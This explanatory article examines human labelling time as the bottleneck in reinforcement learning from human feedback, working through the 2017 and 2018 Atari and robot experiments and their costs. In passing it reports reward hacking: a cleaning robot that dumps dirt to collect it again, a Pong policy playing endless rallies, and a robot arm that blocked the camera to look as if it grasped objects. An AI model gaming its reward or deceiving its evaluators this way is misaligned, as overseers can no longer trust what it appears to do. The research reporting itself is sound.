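# Human time as the bottleneck in learning reward functions from human feedback, and attempts to reduce it

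## What human time means in learning a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. At each moment the thermostat reads the room's temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the part that picks an action for each state. It starts out more or less random, so the temperature swings. Over many episodes, training shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more reward, until the heater turns on when the room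 is cold and off when it is warm.

An engineer can write a thermostat's reward function in one line, but nobody can do the same for most of what people want from machines. A plausible attempt may go wrong in ways that look obvious only afterwards. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), a survey of methods for getting AI systems to do what people want, repeats a classic example in which a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects learns to dump the dirt out and collect it again. Anyone watching would see that this is not cleaning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability to recognise good behaviour without defining it.

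### The loop from behaviour to reward

The simplest arrangement would be for a person to watch everything the program does and reward it directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ruled this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to watch. Instead, they asked people about less than 1% of the behaviour and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements and supply the reward for the rest. The reward model therefore saves human time, and later time-saving methods mostly build on it.

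Their system runs three processes at the same time, and none has to wait for another. In the first, the policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to score well on the current reward model. In the second, the system picks pairs of short clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person, who answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. In the third, the reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its revised scores go back to the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this as one difference between RLHF and more direct ways of involving a person, because the program keeps training while it waits for answers and the person need not be there continuously.

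"The left clip is better" is not a number, and the policy needs numbers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the total rewards of the two clips:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

For example, two five-minute clips of the thermostat might each have one temperature reading a minute. If the room is within the band at four readings in clip A and three in clip B, then R(A) = 4 and R(B) = 3. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers clip A as 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 4 it is about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. They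 also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a tired labeller can press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. That correction lowers 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95.

Training uses the formula to infer rewards from people's answers, adjusting the reward model to make those answers as probable as possible. Under the formula, a person would choose the worse thermostat clip about one time in four, so a single answer is weak evidence of which clip is better. The reward model therefore needs many answers, and each one takes a person a few seconds.

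### Carroll's claim

Carroll, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that the need for human interaction was definitely the method's main bottleneck in "time complexity". He added that there had been some attempts to speed up the process, but that "it's unclear how scalable these methods are to complex domains". He cited one such attempt, a paper published less than a month earlier, in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues added recorded demonstrations to the comparisons in Atari games. He gave no measurements to support either statement.

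In computer science, time complexity normally means how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. Carroll's sentence makes sense only if it refers to how the hours people spend judging grow with the difficulty of the task. It would be hard to defend as a claim about total hours, because by the figures of the day people were hardly a bottleneck. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the 5,000 labels for one Atari game took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in human feedback were already hitting diminishing returns, since computing cost nearly as much as the people did. Both views can be right if Atari games are easy to judge and most other tasks are not.

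### Counting the hours

The total is a matter of multiplication:

human hours = comparisons × seconds per comparison × labellers per comparison ÷ 3,600

The Atari estimate of five hours for 5,000 labels implies 3.6 seconds per label, with one labeller per comparison. That agrees with the three to five seconds that contractors spent on an average question. Any time people spend recording demonstrations for the system is additional.

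Comparisons of professional work take much longer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from 44 occupations compared documents, spreadsheets and other work products made by AI models with those made by human experts. The study tested finished models and did not involve reward learning, but it likewise asked graders which work was better. A comparison took over an hour on average, roughly a thousand times as long as judging an Atari clip. For each model, three graders judged each of three samples on 220 tasks, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is about a working year for one person, though the true total may be somewhat lower because graders sometimes ranked several products in one sitting. If a reward model for such work needed 5,000 labels, as an Atari game did, one grader would need about two and a half working years to provide them.

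Human hours are easy to confuse with three other quantities, and a method can improve one of them without reducing human hours.

The most obvious thing the formula leaves out is money. It counts an hour of a minimum-wage contractor's time the same as an hour of a GDPval grader's, although the grader comes from a pool of experts with an average of 14 years' experience and costs much more. Hiring cheaper workers therefore saves money without saving time.

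Query complexity is the number of questions a method has to ask to reach a given accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) defines it as the total number of pairs that require human feedback, for a learner that sees a stream of pairs and may skip some. Theorists like this measure because they can prove things about it, but it ignores how long each question takes, which can matter a good deal. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Riad Akrour and others, yet less than ten times as much human time, because they showed clips of a second or two where Akrour had shown whole runs. Query complexity therefore greatly overstates how much more human time their method needed. Experimenters count questions too. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by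 Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people and found that the most common measure of feedback was the number of data points, which eight studies reported. Their own virtual-reality experiment suggests that answers also differ in value, since feedback that people volunteered about a robot's movements tracked how safe they felt better than feedback the system asked for.

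Human time is the total time people spend giving feedback, which can differ from elapsed time. Ten labellers working in parallel can finish five hours of comparisons in half an hour, but the human time is still five hours. They can work in parallel only if the questions do not depend on one another. If a method chooses each question based on the last answer, only one labeller can work at a time. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) call it impractical to require human feedback at every round, as many methods with mathematical guarantees do. They instead send out questions in batches.

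A learner that asks questions in batches can adapt less, because it must choose all the questions in a batch before it sees any of the answers. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) analyzes this effect in a simpler problem, finding the best of several options by comparing them in pairs. If the learner makes T comparisons in at most B batches, the guaranteed limit on its losses from trying inferior options contains the factor T^(1/B). With 10,000 comparisons, the factor is 100 for two batches and 10 for four. A few rounds therefore recover much of the benefit of adapting, though each adds a wait. These waits are long in the language-model industry. According to Lambert, a typical contract for comparison data delivers it in weekly batches over about six weeks, however many people are labelling at once.

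### Why labels do not keep

In image recognition, people label a set of photographs once, and any number of models can train on it afterwards. Judgements of behaviour don't last as well, for reasons Paul Christiano explains in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. If they did, people would have to put in the hours only once, and Carroll's bottleneck would matter much less.

His example is a system that answers questions. People could write model answers in advance, but then any answer unlike the human one would count as worthless, and the system would learn to answer the way a person does even where it had a better way of its own. Scoring the system's actual answers avoids this, but the scores are then specific to that system. Another system gives different answers, and so does the same system after more training, so people have to keep supplying new judgements. When a system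 acts in an environment, people also have to supply new judgements because a changed policy reaches situations that the old one never did.

The designer also cannot accept a reward model that is a little out of date, because the policy trains to score well on it and will find whatever behaviour it overrates. This problem, called reward hacking, can set in fast. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small language model to write short stories, with a stronger model standing in for the human expert. When they trained it against a fixed, weaker grader, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell, within a few hundred training steps. They also found the damage difficult to reverse. Their procedure therefore stops training at intervals, collects new expert feedback on what the policy now writes, and updates the grader.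 Christiano and colleagues met the same problem in 2017, when reward models trained only on labels from the start of training did poorly.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two arrangements offline RLHF, in which all the comparisons exist before training begins, and online RLHF, in which more arrive as the policy changes. Offline collection is more convenient for labellers, who can work whenever they like, but it may not save them any work. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that the comparisons must be varied enough to cover whatever the policy will later do, and that this only moves the difficulty to the collection phase.

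Christiano lists three remedies in the Arbital essay. One, which he calls "learning to give feedback", is to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and use it to train the system. This evaluator is the reward model, and he expected that making it work well would be challenging. Another is active learning, which spends the human judgements on the cases most likely to be informative rather than on a random sample. The third is semi-supervised learning, which combines the scarce judgements with other labelled data and with the plentiful unlabelled data that a program produces. He also prefers comparisons to scores because scores need constant adjustment as a system improves. An answer that once deserved eight out of ten may later deserve five, but a judgement that it is better than another answer remains true.

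Christiano also wanted to reduce human time for the sake of safety. He thought that methods with more human interaction tend to be better for keeping AI systems under control, and expected them to lose out to methods with less if the interaction kept taking so much time.

### What makes a domain complex

Carroll did not define "complex domains", and whether a speed-up carries over to them depends on what the phrase means. It could refer to at least three kinds of complexity, which affect different terms in the formula for human hours.

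A domain may be complex because the reward has many parts, which raises the number of comparisons needed. A household wants its heating to keep it warm, but it also cares about the bill, the noise and the wear on the boiler, and the labels have to show how much each of these matters relative to the others. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of d known features and prove an upper bound on the regret of their basic method, meaning the total value lost over T rounds by not yet having the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bound is d^(3/2) × √T, or d^(3/2) / √T per round on average. To keep this average fixed as d rises, T has to grow as d³, so twice as many features would take eight times as many comparisons. This upper bound applies to one method and doesn't establish how many comparisons every method must use. It also assumes that the features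 are already listed, and nobody has a complete list for a well-written letter or a considerate robot.

In other domains, behaviour is hard to judge because its consequences come much later. Suppose a good heating policy lets an empty house go cold all day and starts the heater an hour before anyone comes home. A labeller who sees two minutes of a cold house cannot tell this policy from a broken heater. As Carroll pointed out, the clips have to be long enough to show the result. Christiano and colleagues found that, except for very short clips, the time people needed for each comparison rose roughly in proportion to clip length. A method that halves the number of comparisons does not reduce the extra time each one takes.

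The remaining sense is that the results are hard to judge even when all of them are available. Two GDPval graders agreed only 71% of the time, even though they had the complete work and the reference files. The usual response is to ask more people. Suppose, for simplicity, that one answer is right and that graders err independently. Agreement of 71% then means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, but would take three times the hours. Some of the disagreement is surely not error, though, because the graders were also weighing style, format and relevance. Where people want different things, a larger panel shows how opinion is split but doesn't make the graders agree.

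Ye and Benton distinguish a further category of hard-to-judge work, "fuzzy" domains such as fiction or research plans, where an expert can judge well but can judge only a small number of outputs. Training their story-writer directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 samples. A human expert who spent four minutes reading each 1,000-word story would need about 6,700 hours to score that many. By updating a cheaper grader as training went on, they reached the same quality with a third of the expert samples for stories and a tenth for research plans, although the expert was an AI model in both cases, so no human time was actually saved. Such savings depend on having someone who can tell the better result from the worse. Where no human can, time is no longer the constraint, because spending more hours would only produce more guesses.

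## Comparing video clips: the 2017 Atari and robot experiments

The tasks that Christiano and colleagues chose in 2017 were easier to judge than professional work. Their policies played seven Atari games and controlled eight simulated robots, and a person could usually see within seconds whether a ship had hit its target or a robot had fallen over. But there was too much behaviour for a person to judge all of it. One Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or about 930 hours at 15 steps per second of play, so rewarding every step by hand would have taken one person about 23 forty-hour weeks.

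In some earlier systems, people rewarded the learner directly, and it improved only while they were giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged that this would take too much human time for even the simplest of their tasks. They instead used a reward model, for which people answered 5,500 comparisons per Atari game. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. Human time fell from 930 hours to about five, a factor of nearly 200. The researchers described the reduction as "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", which is too high for Atari if measured in hours.

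### How the system picked its questions

Policy training, the collection of human comparisons and reward model training ran at the same time, each passing its results to the next. The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trained on a different random sample of the same labels, and the policy received the average of their normalised scores. Because the samples differed slightly, the networks tended to agree where the labels gave clear evidence and to differ elsewhere.

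The system used those differences to choose which pairs of clips to show people, a form of active learning. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip a person would prefer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the three networks give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred. The variance is about 0.11, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three predictions are 90%, the variance is zero and the pair is a poor candidate. The same is true if all three are 50%, because the predictions still match even though each one rates the pair a toss-up.

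The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the system asked for fewer labels as training went on. Each Atari game began with 500 comparisons of random play, so that the policy had a usable reward from the start. The labeling rate then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training done. It had halved by 5 million steps and was down to about a tenth by the end, so around half of the remaining 5,000 labels came in the first fifth of the run. For Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give enough weight to the policy's current behavior. By the end of a run, it no longer used about 2,500 of the labels people had provided.

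The researchers also tried to ensure that the policy could learn what to do only from the labels. They blacked out the score on the screen and hid the ends of episodes, since ending the game when the player dies would reveal that dying matters.

### Seven hundred answers for a robot

People answered 700 comparisons for each robot, which would take between 35 minutes and an hour at the contractors' average of three to five seconds per comparison. The contractors had short written rules. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which its centre moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which its centre was higher. These rules described an existing reward function in plain words. The robot experiments therefore tested whether an algorithm could learn a usable version of a known reward from people's answers, which is easier than learning from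 their judgements of something nobody has managed to define.

With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. Christiano and colleagues also tested a simulated teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. People's answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, people did clearly better than the program, apparently because their instructions prioritized standing upright, which turned out to be useful to reward.

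Surprisingly, 1,400 simulated labels produced slightly better policies than the true reward did. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better "shaped", meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the policy got useful signals sooner. A conference reviewer objected that the simulated labels contain only part of the information in the true reward and should therefore do strictly worse. The labels do contain less information, but a reward learned from them can still be easier for a policy to learn from. The published version also mentions more mundane possible explanations, such as a change in the relative scale of the rewards, and the experiments do not show which explanation is right.

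The method's real purpose was to teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, 1,300 comparisons taught the policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted its behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's own account of the work, compares the backflip with one trained on a reward function that its researchers wrote by hand. Writing that function took two hours and produced a less elegant flip, so human feedback saved time even compared with an expert programmer. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and knew exactly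 what they wanted.

OpenAI also described a robot that fooled the people judging it. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

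### People and the simulated teacher on Atari

Atari was harder, and results with the simulated teacher varied considerably between games even when every answer was correct. The scores below come from a later comparison, which left out Space Invaders, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The last column gives the 2017 researchers' assessment.

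| Game | Score, 3,300 simulated labels | Score, 5,500 simulated labels | Against training on the game's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | – | – | Never equal, though often past the first level |
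| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both struggled |

The extra 2,200 labels made no difference in four of the six games with scores, but they more than doubled the score in Q*bert. The number of labels needed for Atari therefore depends a good deal on the game.

On most games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues found that 5,500 human labels were often worth about as much as 3,300 simulated ones. At that rate, a project planned from simulated results would need two thirds more labels. They suggested that contractors made mistakes, judged by different standards, and worked at uneven rates, which left too many labels describing the same stretch of training.

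Q*bert and Enduro departed from this pattern in opposite directions. In Q*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one and avoiding enemies. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, while the one trained on simulated labels scored 13,000. The researchers thought that short clips of the game might be confusing. Ibarz and colleagues later compared reward models for the game and found evidence consistent with this. Over 25 steps, the model trained on simulated labels captured fine distinctions, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, that the model trained on human labels missed. Over 1,000 steps both fitted the true score well. A test with simulated labels could not have revealed the problem, because those labels are computed from the score and don't depend on anyone counting tiles in a clip of under two seconds.

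In Enduro, human labellers trained a better policy than the simulated teacher did. Points come from passing other cars, and a policy that steers at random hardly ever passes one. The simulated teacher's feedback was therefore of little use, and the policy trained on it scored nothing. Human labellers favoured any progress towards passing a car, so their policy could improve before it had ever passed one. It outscored the same learning algorithm trained on the true score.

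In *Learning through human feedback*, a post on DeepMind's website, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures than the paper was. They wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q*bert and Breakout.

The human results come from one run per task, while the simulated teacher's results are averages of three runs on Atari and five on the robot tasks. With so few runs, the gap between people and the simulated teacher is only a rough estimate, and a small difference on any one game could be luck. In two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that simulated feedback is always reliable, consistent and fast, and so leaves out tiredness, distraction, delay and disagreement. In one of their examples,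 Hopper, the policy progressed irregularly because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

### When random questions did better

Active selection was the part of the system most directly intended to reduce the number of answers needed, but the evidence for it was weak. Christiano and colleagues tested their design by removing one component at a time, with the simulated teacher giving 700 labels per robot task and about 5,500 per game. Some tasks went better when they chose pairs of clips at random instead of choosing those with the most disagreement. They called their selection rule a crude approximation and thought the right approach would be to estimate how much each answer would help the learner. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues dropped ensemble-based selection from their Atari work, reporting that it had not improved on random choice and had slowed updates to the reward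 model.

A program gave the answers in the 2017 experiment, so tired or confused labellers cannot explain the result. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to move a point across a square to a goal, and plotted where the questions came from. The clips with the most disagreement mostly showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on such clips may make the reward model more accurate overall but help the policy little, because the policy needs accurate rewards in the places it visits now. Asking only about recent behaviour worked much better. When Hu and colleagues instead took a fifth or a half of the questions from the whole history of training, performance on simulated walking tasks declined.

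This probably explains much of the trouble in later systems, which choose questions from a long record of old behaviour. It fits the 2017 system less well. According to the conference version, Christiano and colleagues already drew their candidate pairs from the policy's latest behaviour, and selection by disagreement still hurt performance in some cases. The ensemble may also be partly responsible, since the spread of three predictions is a very rough measure of a reward model's uncertainty.

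Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, still describe disagreement within an ensemble as the most common way of choosing questions by uncertainty. They prefer information gain, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. For the networks that gave 90%, 50% and 10%, the averaged prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the individual predictions have an average uncertainty of 0.65 bits. An answer should therefore give about 0.35 bits of information about which network is right. If all three networks rated a pair at 50%, an answer would give no information about which is right.

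Computing this well takes many more than three reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik instead keep a running estimate of which reward models are plausible, letting the network's parameters vary in only a few directions, and sample as many models as they need from that estimate. On simulated control tasks, their method learned from comparisons at least as efficiently as four other ways of estimating uncertainty. Better uncertainty estimates matter only if choosing comparisons by uncertainty is worth the effort. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried an active method in *LEMUR*, a system that learns several conflicting objectives from different teachers, but it gave only a modest gain, and they kept random selection as their standard.

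### When to ask, and how much to show

The timing of the labelling mattered a great deal. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the offline reward models did poorly even though they had nearly as many labels as the normal ones (5,000 against 5,500 on Atari). In Pong, a game of table tennis, the policy trained with an offline reward model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues described these rallies as reward hacking.

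Online collection therefore got better results from nearly the same number of answers, but it made them more awkward to give. Contractors had to spread about five hours of answering over a training run of about a day, with most of the answers near the beginning. They signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and when the server ran out of clips they had to wait and refresh the page. The figure of three to five seconds per answer does not include this waiting.

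Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, because neighbouring frames are so alike. When people compared single frames instead of clips, the robots learned much less from each answer. The best clip length also depends on how long people take to answer. Answering time was roughly proportional to length for longer clips, but people needed some time to understand any scene, so cutting clips to less than one or two seconds hardly sped them up.

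Suppose a labeller takes three seconds to compare two clips of any length up to 1.5 seconds, and that doubling the length from there doubles the time. Half-second clips then take as long to compare as 1.5-second clips but give less information. Three-second clips take twice as long but give less than twice the information. Labellers therefore provide the most information per hour when clips are just long enough that any extra length would add to the comparison time, and Christiano and colleagues chose their clips this way.

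That reasoning assumes that the information in a clip grows smoothly with its length, which may not have been true in Q*bert if people could not tell what was happening. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), in which people rated clips of Hopper one at a time, found 50 steps too short to assess the robot's behaviour. The researchers capped clips at 200 steps because much longer ones are harder for reward models to learn from. The 2017 clips ran from 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. Comparing two clips may take less context than rating one alone, so the studies do not contradict each other, but the right length evidently depends on the question people are asked as well as the robot. The kink does not help where results appear only after minutes or days.

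The same trade-off affects other forms of feedback. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares types of feedback given the same amount of human time. The researchers estimated this time by multiplying the measured average time per question by the number of questions. Comparisons took longer to answer than simpler labels, but after 20 minutes of human time, every method that used comparisons was well ahead.

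### The $36 argument

Christiano and colleagues' claim of diminishing returns rests on a footnote that compares $25 of computing with $36 of labour for one Atari game. The $25 is one day's rent for a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, at about $700 a month. The $36 assumes the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour. The version of the paper in the conference proceedings contains neither the claim nor the footnote.

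Those figures total $61. Halving the number of labels would save a worthwhile $18, or 30%. A tenfold reduction would save $32, but a hundredfold reduction would save only another $3, because most of the remaining cost would be computing. The argument therefore holds for Atari in 2017, but only after the first large saving.

The computing estimate seems fairly accurate. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, paid about $0.85 an hour, or $20 a day, for a machine with the same graphics card. Reproducing the 2017 system took eight months and cost about $850 in computing. Much of that went on debugging and repeated runs, since identical settings succeeded only one time in three on even the simplest task. Repeats can add to the labour bill as well as the computing bill. They need little extra labour only when a simulated teacher answers or old labels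 can be reused. In a task with no known score, each new run produces new behaviour for people to judge, so each failure costs another $25 in computing and $36 in labour.

The labour cost depends on the pay, the time per answer and the number of answers. At the minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost more than the $25 of computing if each answer takes more than 2.5 seconds. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour for similar Atari clips, or 4.8 seconds each, which would raise the labour cost from $36 to $48. The next table keeps the 5,000 labels and varies the pay and the time per answer. The $30 wage is only an illustration.

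| Time per answer | Hours for 5,000 labels | Cost at $7.25 an hour | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 5 | $36 | $150 |
| 1 minute | 83 | $604 | $2,500 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | $36,250 | $150,000 |

Harder tasks usually need more computing too, so the $25 figure would also rise, but the two costs need not rise together. The time a person needs to judge a result depends on the task, and a policy that takes little computing to train may still produce results that take an hour to check. The number of answers needed can also rise or fall from one task to another. The robots needed 700, about $5 worth, while in Q*bert 5,500 human answers were not enough to clear the first level.

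In a June 2017 post, Leike and colleagues wrote that reviewing several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was "something that will need to be reduced" before the method could apply to real-world problems.

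## Adding demonstrations: the 2018 Atari experiments

Leike and Legg returned to the problem the next year with Ibarz and three others, in the paper that Carroll cited as an attempt to speed up the process. They let the policy start by copying a skilled player, hoping that these demonstrations would make up for two weaknesses of comparisons.

One problem is poor exploration. In some games, a new policy's random play makes no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player moves through a temple full of traps, and points are rare. If every clip shows the player dying in the first room, people have no reason to prefer one clip over another, and their answers teach the policy little.

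The other weakness is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. The researchers assumed that a person answers 750 questions an hour, which would convey at most 750 bits, and estimated the actual amount at a few hundred. A person playing the game makes 54,000 choices an hour among 18 possible actions. Consecutive choices are too similar for each to add new information, but an hour of play should still give the policy much more information about how to get through the game than an hour of comparisons.

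### Copying first, comparing afterwards

Training began with recordings of an expert game tester playing. The policy estimated how much reward would follow each possible action, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. Imitation training raised the estimate for the tester's action until it exceeded the others by a set margin. The policy then played the game, and the system drew 500 pairs of clips from that play for labelling. The reward model trained on those labels, and the policy trained on the recordings again, this time with the reward model scoring the tester's actions.

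After that, training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The procedure resembled the 2017 one, except that the reward model trained on all the labels so far instead of only the latest 3,000. When people did the labelling, they worked through a batch about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The recordings stayed in the policy's memory throughout, and the policy was still trained to imitate them.

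Some experiments added automatic labels. The system matched each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the player's recordings and marked the recorded clip as better. This produced 1,000 extra labels without human input. This method assumes that any clip of the player is better than any clip of the policy, which is reasonable only if the player is much better than the policy.

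### Results in nine games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. A simulated teacher made most of the comparisons, with three runs of each experiment. Human contractors made them only in the version with demonstrations and no automatic labels, on the two longest schedules.

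The table gives scores from the full schedule with the simulated teacher. In the last column, the policy had the recordings and trained on the game's true score instead of a learned reward. The recording times assume 15 steps per second.

| Game | Recordings (minutes) | Player's average score | Comparisons only | Comparisons, recordings and automatic labels | Recordings and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
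| BeamRider | 43 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 12 | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 47 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 37 | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 20 | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 12 | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 84 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
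| Seaquest | 64 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Recordings made a large difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no number of comparisons alone produced any progress, so the recordings made learning possible rather than faster. Even with recordings, the policy for Montezuma's Revenge scored less than a tenth of the human player's score.

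Adding comparisons also improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where it made performance much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. With those labels, the policy outscored the one trained on the true score. Points are so rare in Private Eye that most pairs of clips contain none, so the simulated teacher can only rate the two clips as equal, while the automatic labels at least gave the reward model something to learn from.

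In Enduro, where the player averaged 641 points, a policy that kept imitating the player scored lower than one that had never seen the recordings. Phasing out the imitation during training helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still needed the guidance. Breakout had a similar but smaller problem. The best strategy there is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it, which the player never did, and labelling the player's clips as better than the policy's lowered the score. A designer therefore has to know roughly how good the demonstrator is compared with what the policy could achieve, which may be unknown in a new task.

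The paper reports superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but the human player used for comparison was not very good at either game, losing at Pong by an average of eight points.

Comparisons with the 2017 scores are also difficult because the reinforcement learning algorithm had changed. Without any recordings, the new algorithm raised the Enduro score from 0 to 1,600 and cut the BeamRider score from 10,000 to 3,000. The number of labels needed evidently depends on the algorithm as well as the task, so an estimate made with one algorithm may be far off for another.

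### Did demonstrations halve human time?

According to Ibarz and colleagues, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Their main chart for this claim includes only the labels, but an appendix adds the time spent playing. The BeamRider demonstrations took 38,665 steps, or 43 minutes at 15 steps a second, and a labeller could have answered about 540 questions in that time.

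The 43 minutes of recording add proportionally more to a short labeling schedule than to a long one. The full schedule of 6,800 labels takes 9.1 hours. If the recordings reduce the number of labels needed to 3,400, total human time, including the 43 minutes, falls to 5.2 hours, a saving of 42%. Reducing a schedule of 3,400 labels to 1,700 with the same 43 minutes of recording saves only 34%. To halve the human time for that schedule, the recordings would have to replace about two thirds of the labels.

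The best evidence for the claim combines all nine games, with each score rescaled so that random play is 0 and the best result in that game is 1. With recordings, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score in any game was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons alone. The recordings lasted 37 minutes on average, so the total human time was again 5.2 hours against 9.1, a little over half.

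But the recordings did not halve human time in the typical game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no amount of labelling could replace the recordings, so the saving can't be expressed as a ratio. The researchers found no significant benefit from imitating the recordings in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, and found harm in Enduro and possibly Seaquest. In those five games, the time spent playing mostly just added to the total human time.

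Q*bert is the clearest case of saving human time. With recordings and 1,133 labels, the policy scored higher than it did with 6,800 labels alone. That is 2.9 hours of human time, including 84 minutes of play, compared with 9.1 hours. However, the 9.1 hours are a weak baseline, because without recordings the policy scored higher with 3,400 labels (7,800) than with 6,800 (5,800). Compared with the 4.5 hours that 3,400 labels would take, the saving is at most about a third.

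The demonstration time reported in the appendix understates the human time involved, because it covers only the minutes of play in the final recordings and leaves out practice, discarded attempts and the years it takes to become an expert tester. The recordings also came from an earlier project, so this one spent no time making them. However, training with half the recordings gave similar scores to the full set, and a fifth of them, usually a single game, still brought a significant improvement.

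A conference reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper asked for a direct test of whether people should spend extra time on demonstrations or on labels. The paper has no such test, though using all the demonstrations instead of half made little difference, which suggests that more would have added little. The same reviewer worried most about the reliance on a simulated teacher. The hours in the appendix are mostly estimates of how long people would have taken to give the answers that a program gave, and people's answers were often less useful. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on learning from preferences still uses a known reward function in place of people because of the cost.

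### When people tried to help

Human labels worked about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in BeamRider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

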